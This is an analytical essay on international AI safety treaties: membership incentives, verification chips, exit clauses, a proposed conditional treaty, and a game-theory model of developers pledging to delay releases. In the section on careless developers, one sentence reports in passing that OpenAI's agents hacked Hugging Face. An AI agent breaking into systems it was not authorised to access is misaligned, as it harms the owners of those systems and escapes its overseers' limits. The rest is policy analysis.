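Everyone benefits from a safer world, including those who did nothing to bring it about, so agreements often offer members something that outsiders don't get. Scholefield and colleagues describe three kinds of incentive in proposals for AI treaties: a joint research programme, shared access to AI resources, and better terms of trade. They cite a 2022 review in which Hoffman and colleagues found that treaties tended to be more effective when they concerned trade or finance and had enforcement mechanisms.

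In the ten-state example, an outsider loses 7 by joining, so a benefit worth slightly more than 7 would bring it in. If the four founders paid 7 to each of the six outsiders, the total would be 42, or 10.5 per founder. With all ten states in the agreement, each founder would earn 20 and keep 9.5 after the payments, compared with the 2 it earns now. But each newcomer would end up with 27, so every state would rather be a newcomer than a founder, and they might all wait for an offer.

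Offering technology as an incentive to join needs special care. Scher and colleagues would offer joiners access to computers, which could attract a country without its own chips, and members could withdraw that access if the country broke the rules. Handing over chips or model weights would be harder to reverse and could help the recipient build what the agreement is meant to prevent.

### Verification that outsiders can see

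Inspections reassure members, but an outsider may also want evidence that the signatories are keeping to the agreement's limits. Without it, the outsider could treat their promises as a trick.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, study chips with tamper-resistant parts that could prove how a data centre has used them. Two rival blocs could each supply one of two processors and have the chip shut down if the processors' outputs differed, so neither bloc would have to trust the other's processor. A third country could also trust the chip, provided it believed the two blocs weren't colluding.

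Fast verification also makes it less attractive to break an agreement. Aarne and Petrie calculate that two blocs might both keep to one if each values winning the race at 1.5 times the present balance of power, the first to defect has at most a 75% chance of winning, and racing carries at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. To see how this could work, let the present balance be worth 1, losing 0 and a catastrophe −1. Defecting is then worth

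0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5 − 0.1 ≈ 0.91

which is less than 1, so both stay. If slow detection raised the defector's chance of winning to 90%, defecting would be worth about 1.12, and the agreement would break down. The model has no third bloc. One that was free to race would make staying in less attractive to both.

McBride and Thierer think monitoring requires access to models, data and code, and they doubt that companies would ever give foreign inspectors that access. Chips that prove narrow claims could reduce this problem, because the operator would know exactly what it was revealing. But Aarne and Petrie think existing commercial security designs would often be inadequate for international use. Better evidence would also have a drawback, since an outsider that could confirm a pause would know how much time it had to catch up.

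### Review dates and exits

An outsider's progress can make restraint unsafe for signatories, so they need a way to respond. Finke's proposal gives a new organisation five years to write conditions for relaxing the limits. If the parties can't agree on those conditions by then, they may extend the agreement for two years or end it. The proposed notice period for withdrawal is four months, which is shorter than in about 70% of the 86 agreements in a study that Finke cites.

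A fixed end date is risky because developers who expect the limits to lapse can spend the last year preparing to race. Withdrawal by a single state can be disputed, and many states still don't recognise North Korea's departure from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 instead allowed any party, after a minimum term, to end the treaty for everyone by giving two years' notice, without having to give a reason.

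Signatories could also tie the cap on training runs to what outsiders do. If an outsider acquired enough chips for a training run at the cap, the members could raise the cap together instead of leaving the agreement one by one. This extends Finke's idea of relaxation conditions, and nobody has tried it. It would keep inspections and shared safety work going, but it would let the outsider influence how far the members hold back. An outsider that valued their restraint would have a reason to stay below the trigger, but one that wanted the cap gone could deliberately acquire enough chips to reach it.

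### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

Scholefield and colleagues propose a "conditional" treaty that combines several of these elements. Development continues unless tests show that a particular model is too risky. The condition does not refer to how many states have joined.

Under the proposed treaty, oversight would begin when a model's training uses more than a certain amount of computing power. National AI safety institutes would set and revise this threshold. Earlier proposals range from 10^21 to 10^25 operations, a ten-thousandfold difference, so the choice would determine whether the treaty covers a few models or many.

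Safety institutes or other public bodies would test models above the threshold at intervals during development, with access to the models' inner workings. Accredited private firms could audit the developer's security and management. If the institutes found an unacceptable risk, the government concerned would have to ensure that development paused. Cloud companies would have to identify their customers and report how much computing power those customers used. Members would track chips and inspect sites. The rules would ideally cover military models too, and they would apply even to an international research laboratory.

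The treaty does not settle what happens when the institutes are unsure whether a model poses an unacceptable risk. It says they should be convinced that the model does not, but orders a pause when they determine that it does. Many models could fall in between, because tests cannot yet certify that a model is safe. Depending on whether uncertainty requires a pause, the treaty could stop most frontier development or very little of it.

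The treaty depends on the United States and China being members, but the listed provisions set no minimum number of ratifications and have no clause on non-member states. Some of its rules would still reach outsiders. For example, a developer from a non-member country would appear in a cloud company's reports if it rented computers in a member country, but would largely escape the rules if it used its own data centre at home.

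This design makes it easier to recruit governments that think the danger is exaggerated, because they should expect few pauses and so see joining as less burdensome than joining a general halt. But if the institutes paused an American model while an outsider trained a similar one, the treaty would give the members no agreed response. It could add a minimum based on computing power, a duty to warn outsiders of the finding, and an exit or a higher threshold if an outsider went ahead, though none of these is in the proposal.

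### Does it leave the field to the careless?

The most serious objection to any partial agreement is that it slows careful developers while careless ones continue. McBride and Thierer argue that global safety agreements will never bind illiberal nations and that the United States would be foolish to restrict itself. Scher and colleagues want a halt but accept much of this premise, writing that if only cautious actors stop, others will carry on towards superintelligence.

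A partial agreement can increase the total risk if outsiders respond by becoming more dangerous. Suppose five developers each have an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, so the chance that at least one does is 41%. Three of them sign an agreement that halves their own risk. If the other two don't react, the total falls to 31%. If they rush to take advantage and their risk doubles to 20% each, the total rises to 45%. The agreement does more harm than good if their risk rises above about 17% each. With four signatories, the last developer's risk would have to rise above about 27%.

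The objection holds when outsiders are close behind, can get their own chips, and respond to others' restraint by taking fewer safety precautions. It is also stronger when the agreement restricts speed and the first to finish gains lasting control. In Gan's simulations, badly timed limits on a leader raised global risk.

McBride and Thierer's argument is much weaker when the signatories themselves account for most of the danger. For example, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, and no less careful rival was involved. The argument is also weaker when outsiders depend on members for chips, and it gives little reason to oppose requirements that barely delay a release, such as better protection against theft.

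Another criticism is that regulation favours large labs, which can absorb fixed costs that start-ups cannot. Ya Libnan reports that David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's proposals for legislation "regulatory capture" for this reason. A high computing threshold answers much of this criticism, but it also exempts smaller models, which can be dangerous if people download them and remove the safeguards.

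### Five developers and three pledges

Suppose three of five leading developers are willing to delay each new model by eight weeks for outside testing, a fourth is undecided, and the fifth refuses. The numbers that follow are invented, and applying them to real companies is inference.

A developer that holds back loses 7, including the value of lost customers. Each developer that holds back also reduces a shared danger, and that reduction is worth 2 to every developer. A developer that doesn't hold back also gains customers worth 1 from each rival that does.

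| Pledge | Undecided developer stays out | Undecided developer signs |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional | 9 | 1 |
| Starts at four signatures | 0 | 1 |
| Unconditional, and published results double its estimate of the danger | 15 | 9 |
| Unconditional, and published results make customers prefer tested models | 3 | 4 |

If the three developers pledge unconditionally to hold back, the undecided developer does better by not joining them. Each of the three would then lose 1, so their pledge might not last.

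Anthropic is a real case of a developer going first. *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 the company said it had delayed the start of pre-training for its next top model from November to January, by six weeks or more. Smaller research continued, which would make up for some of the delay. Amodei believes that such examples lead rivals to follow. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices made them choose it, and says those companies then take more interest. The blogger thezvi finds this plausible but suspects that some recruits name a practice to show they fit in, which would give rivals an exaggerated idea of its appeal. In the example, an undecided developer would sign if doing so gained it recruits worth more than 8.

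A pledge that takes effect only when four developers have signed gives the undecided developer a reason to join. If it stays out, nobody holds back and it gets nothing, so it signs for a gain of 1. This works only if it believes the other three would not hold back without its signature. A developer that has already slowed down alone would find it harder to make that threat believable.

Published test results could change how much developers value restraint or what customers want. Frightening results might double the value of each developer's restraint from 2 to 4, but the undecided developer would still prefer to stay out of an unconditional pledge, because it would also value the others' restraint more. Results help more if they change what customers want. Suppose an untested developer now loses 1 to each tested rival, and a developer loses only 4 by holding back. The undecided developer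 then gains slightly by signing. If reassuring results reduced the value of restraint below 1.75, even the pledge that takes effect once four developers sign would fail.

The refuser is harder to influence. If it thinks the danger is imaginary, it gains 3 from an unconditional pledge by three rivals and 4 from a pledge that starts with four, so it has no commercial reason to talk the undecided developer out of signing. It might still do so if it feared becoming the only holdout and an easy target for regulators. Published test results could put pressure on it through its customers. With four tested rivals, it would lose 4 whether it signed or stayed out, so slightly more pressure would lead it to sign. With only three, it would still stay out.

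The most promising combination is probably to publish test results immediately and delay the restraint until four parties have signed. The undecided developer and its customers would then see the evidence, but the developer wouldn't benefit from a pause it hadn't joined. If the developer that refuses to sign objects on principle and its customers don't care about testing, the remaining option is legislation. Amodei told members of Congress much the same in his November essay, writing that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law". Such a law would bind the developer only if it operated in a country that passed one.
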